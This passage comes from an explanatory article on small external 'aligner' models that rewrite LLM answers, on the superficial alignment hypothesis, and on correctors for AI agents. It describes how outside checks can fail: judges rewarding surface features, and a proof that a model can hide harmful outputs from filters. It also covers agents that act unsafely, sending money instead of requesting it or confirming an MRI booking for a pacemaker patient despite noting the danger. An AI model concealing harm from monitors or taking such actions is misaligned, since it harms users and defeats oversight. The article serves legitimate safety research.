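Ji and colleagues did run such tests. Their seven-billion-parameter corrector raised scores by an average of 2.9 percent on HumanEval (writing Python code) and 5.8 percent on MATH (school competition problems), and none of the 11 models got worse on either. They attribute this partly to the corrector's tendency, encouraged by its warm-up training, to copy answers to unfamiliar questions. A corrector can therefore avoid the tax, at least with that training. The squad's aligners had no such warm-up and depend on BERT inspectors to keep them from rewriting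 code and mathematics, but the inspectors' training data did not label these as a separate kind of text.

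## Can alignment be separated from the model?

Alignment can be partly separated from the model. A small external model can change the tone of an answer, and often make it less harmful, with little knowledge of the subject. It cannot reliably correct the larger model's factual errors, and rewriting an answer does not undo anything the larger model has already done with a tool.

### Content plus style

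Ngweta and colleagues explain their idea with a simple mathematical model. A language model turns a question x into a list of d numbers, φ(x), which determines how likely each possible answer is. They assume that

φ(x) = f(x) + Σₖ θₖ Tₖ(x),

where f(x) is the content, Tₖ(x) is the direction of the k-th style, and θₖ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. Aligning a model then means changing its θs and leaving f alone. An aligner for style k takes x and φ(x) and returns φ(x) + Tₖ(x). The function f is hard to learn because it includes everything the model has memorised, while the authors assume that Tₖ is much simpler. An inspector should be easier still, since it returns only one number.

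Suppose φ(x) has two numbers. The first encodes the route an answer recommends from Boston to New York, and the second encodes how polite the answer is. A curt model gives (3, 0), and the politeness style is (0, 2). The aligner adds the two to get (3, 2), the same route in a politer answer. For another question, the model gives (−1, 0) and the same addition gives (−1, 2). The aligner needs no information about where the 3 or the −1 came from.

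But if the right first number is 5, adding (0, 2) does not fix it. That answer needs (2, 0), and other questions need different corrections, so learning the right correction for every question is about as hard as learning f. The example also shows why the aligner needs an inspector. Without one, the aligner would move an already polite answer from (3, 2) to (3, 4), which may be too polite.

Real aligners have less information than the formula uses, because they receive one finished answer instead of φ(x). They also have to write the new answer in full, so they can damage content that the formula leaves untouched.

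Ngweta, Yurochkin and co-authors tested the idea in a simulation. Each input was 100 random numbers, and the content was f(x) = tanh(Wx), where W is a 50 × 100 table of weights and tanh squeezes each of the 50 results into the range from −1 to 1. A style was a fixed list of 50 numbers, most of them zero, added to every output. 500 examples were enough to train both the aligner, a sparse linear regression, and the inspector, a standard classifier.

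Five hundred examples are enough because subtracting the original output from the restyled one cancels the content and leaves the same 50 numbers every time. Each example therefore measures the same short list, and a method that assumes most of the numbers are zero can easily find the rest. Predicting the restyled output from x alone would mean learning a nonlinear function of 100 variables, and the authors consider 500 examples too few for that.

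The simulation therefore supports the claim that if alignment is a simple change of style, aligners are easy to train. It can't show that alignment is such a change, because it was built on that assumption.

### Several criteria at once

"Aligners: Decoupling LLMs and Alignment" also uses the simulation to test how correcting one criterion affects another. When the two styles were independent, the program needed both aligners to reach its target scores. When the styles reinforced each other, one aligner was enough. When they conflicted, the program stopped without reaching the target. The paper plots a single input for each case, so these results illustrate what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

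Two conflicting aligners can still improve both qualities if each adds more to its own than the other takes away. Suppose the two numbers now measure ethics and helpfulness, in that order, and the ethical aligner adds (2, −1) while the helpful aligner adds (−1, 2). Together they add (1, 1), so alternating between them eventually improves both. If they instead add (1, −1) and (−1, 1), they cancel out, and more rounds won't help.

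On real text, *Aligners: Decoupling LLMs and Alignment* applies the Phi-2 squad to answers from base Llama-2-70B. Most of the improvement in all three inspectors' scores came from the first aligner, a pattern the paper compares to the reinforcing case. But individually, the helpful aligner raised all three scores considerably, while the ethical and factuality aligners mainly raised their own. If the styles simply overlapped, those two aligners should also have raised the helpfulness score considerably.

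A more likely explanation is that base models often fail to answer the question, so a rewrite that answers it looks better by every standard. Conflicts are more likely when the original answer is already good, such as a careful refusal, but a base model would give few such answers.

The three inspectors may also share errors. If they all reward the same features of Falcon-40B's revised answers, such as greater length, an aligner that has learned to reproduce those features could raise every score without making an answer more ethical or accurate. The authors measured these cross-effects only with their own inspectors.

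### Is alignment mostly style?

The paper's training examples give mixed evidence on whether alignment can be separated from the model. In one, the user asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York, and the model replies with an obscenity and says it doesn't know. The correction makes the reply polite, which is a change of style, but it also adds content by recommending two navigation apps. In another, the user asks who the first president of South Africa was, and the correction replaces "Thabo Mbeki" with "Nelson Mandela". That correction leaves the style unchanged and requires knowing the fact.

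Even so, part of the factuality criterion resembles style. Four of its seven examples are about questions that don't give enough information to answer, and a small model could learn the habit of pointing this out. Ngweta and colleagues concede that correcting hallucinations (invented or false statements) remains difficult and may require more powerful aligners. That fits the factuality aligners' poor results with GPT-4 as judge.

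Chunting Zhou and colleagues addressed a wider version of this question in 2023. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. Their evidence was that 1,000 well-chosen examples could turn a base model into a good assistant.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained only the final layer of Llama 2's base versions to imitate the chat versions. This layer converts the model's internal state into scores for the next word. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the training reduced the rate of harmful answers from 66 percent to zero, the same as the chat model. On school mathematics problems, the base model scored 3.7 percent,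 the modified model 14.0 and the chat model 23.0, so the training recovered only about half the gain.

One of their examples shows the difference. When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the modified model showed its working step by step, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

Two further results from Chen and colleagues support the aligners proposal. They trained a variant that reads only the model's scores for likely next words. The correction it learned from the seven-billion-parameter model also worked on the 13-billion one, reducing harmful answers from 80 percent to zero. They also showed that a separate module can still work after fine-tuning has made the model less safe. Fine-tuning a chat model on data they class as benign raised its harmful answers from zero to 96 percent, and attaching the saved correction brought them down to 8 percent.

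*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of automatic judges, describes evidence that safety judges rely partly on surface features, such as whether a model refuses. A corrector that changes only style could therefore score as safer than it is.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object to limiting "superficial" to the final layer. They define the complexity of a task, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of at least δ:

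C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it needs. On the same kind of school mathematics, the base models they tested scored less than 30 percent, but a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest one to 72.2 percent. So a very small addition can bring out a lot of ability. Reaching the best possible score took a much larger program, about six gigabytes for one three-billion-parameter model when starting from the pre-trained version. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results do not directly concern safety.

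There is also evidence that later training changes more than the format of answers. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found that, in a one-billion-parameter model, a little fine-tuning was enough to teach the format, while reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

Even if the hypothesis is largely true, it supports the case for aligners less than it seems to. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got their results by drawing on knowledge inside the large model, which an aligner can't access. If Llama-2-70B contains the fact about Mandela but answers "Mbeki", a better prompt might bring out the right name, but a small aligner that reads only the wrong answer would have to contain the fact too.

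### Correctors closer to the model

Later designs give the corrector more access to the model, usually at the cost of being able to move it to other models. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small language model that corrects each word while the large one is writing. It multiplies the two models' probabilities:

P_aligned(y | x) ∝ P_large(y | x) · Q_small(y | x).

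Suppose the large model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the small one gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, which become 0.27 and 0.73 after rescaling, so the second word becomes more likely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the same form as φ + T. Users also see the first words almost immediately.

One trained module improved two versions of the same model, including one already trained on human preferences. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with such training, a one-billion-parameter module raised the helpfulness score from 68.0 to 72.2 percent and the harmlessness score from 73.1 to 79.9 percent, as judged by GPT-4. But the module and the model it is paired with must use the same vocabulary, which rules out even some pairs within the Llama family.

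The same tests included a one-billion-parameter version of the Peking University Aligner, which lowered the helpfulness score to 55.3 percent. *Leveraging Importance Sampling* attributes this partly to a mismatch between the answers the corrector was trained on, which people had rejected, and the quite different answers it received from the large model. Ngweta and colleagues' aligners, trained on Falcon-40B's mistakes, face a similar mismatch. The comparison puts the Peking design at a disadvantage, though, because its original version had seven billion parameters.

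*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the squad. It rewrites complete answers, but a single router replaces the separate inspectors and sends each harmful answer to one of six correctors, for harms such as social bias, profanity and violence. The router and correctors are adapters, small sets of extra weights that switch on inside the base model. They can reuse the computation the model did while writing its answer, which removes much of the delay. But the operator needs access to the model's weights, and the speed advantage disappears if the adapters check another model's answers. The system also corrects only one kind of harm per answer.

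The router did well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 80 percent on three safety datasets. The correctors were less impressive, because IBM's ordinary Granite models, given only a prompt, corrected answers about as well as the trained adapters. This weakens the case for training specialised correctors, at least for common harms. Campbell and colleagues say their method preserves performance on other tasks, but they did not test this in their main results.

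*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (Kishore, 2026) did test it. Its module reads the final internal state of a small Gemma model and adjusts the model's scores for the next word, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The module raised the number of correct answers on a 60-question exam from 7 to 32. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable weights throughout the model, reached 50. But LoRA also reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62.5 to 32.0 percent, while Kishore's module left it unchanged.

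The correction results are somewhat weaker than they appear. Kishore reports that the module "corrects 53.3% of base-model errors", but that figure is its total score, 32 out of 60. Its net gain was 25 answers out of the 53 that the base model got wrong, or 47 percent. All 60 questions were also in the training data. The module is tied to one model because it depends on that model's internal state and vocabulary.

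Another of Kishore's experiments is relevant to the alignment tax. He inserted a corrector at an early layer, again without changing the base model's weights. After preference training, the MMLU score fell to 13 percent. This was a single run with 30 MMLU questions, and he didn't keep the logs. Still, it illustrates why freezing the base model isn't enough to preserve its abilities.

### The limits of checking from outside

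Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient external filter can distinguish from safe ones. They also report barriers for filters that modify prompts or outputs, though the theorem they state for this in their introduction covers only prompts. They conclude that safety cannot come from filters that lack access to the model's internals.

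This result concerns the worst case, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. Most of the errors that aligners correct are obvious, such as refusing to hire someone for being gay. An aligner that removes many of these is useful even if it could miss a well-disguised one. The objection is stronger against a model that deliberately conceals harm. It applies most directly to the inspector, because the aligner never sees an answer that the inspector has passed.

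Training the model itself is not a complete solution either. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests improved the model's behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles behind good behaviour, and on stories of AIs behaving well, generalised better. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also writes that alignment training at Anthropic often generalises poorly, changing behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer can combine such training with an external corrector.

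### When the model acts

Language models increasingly work as agents, which use tools to send emails, change files or make payments. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user asks an agent to request $30, but the agent prepares to send money instead. An aligner that corrects the agent's final message could make that message more polite or more honest, but only after the money had been sent.

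An agent can describe a problem correctly and still act unsafely. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one case an agent noted that a booking was for an MRI scan, which is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, and confirmed it anyway. With one DeepSeek model at its default setting, the agent wrote down the conflict before acting in 81 to 87 percent of the runs in which it did harm.

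Some newer correctors therefore intervene before the agent acts. *MirrorGuard* (2026) gives a corrector the user's instruction, the history, what is on the screen and the agent's latest written thought. The corrector is meant to copy a safe and sensible thought word for word, and to rewrite an unsafe one so that the agent still pursues the user's goal, but safely. This corrector is close to an aligner, and it also decides when to rewrite.

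*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested a similar method, in which the agent chooses its next action again after reading the corrected thought. The corrector raised the share of legitimate work completed in all ten combinations of model and agent software tested. Safety on tasks with a hidden malicious purpose stayed the same or improved in eight. The same trained corrector worked throughout, which is good evidence that this kind of module can move between models.

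The results from *SEAM* and *AgentBoundary* are compatible if the content of the thought matters. Noticing a danger may not change the agent's next step, but a rewritten thought can include a decision, such as asking the user before confirming. Correcting thoughts depends on the agent writing down the reasoning that drives its actions, and Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without doing so. Checking each tool call avoids that dependence but can block legitimate work. In the *AgentBoundary* tests, a system that checked tool calls completed less of the difficult but harmless work than the thought corrector did on all four models compared.
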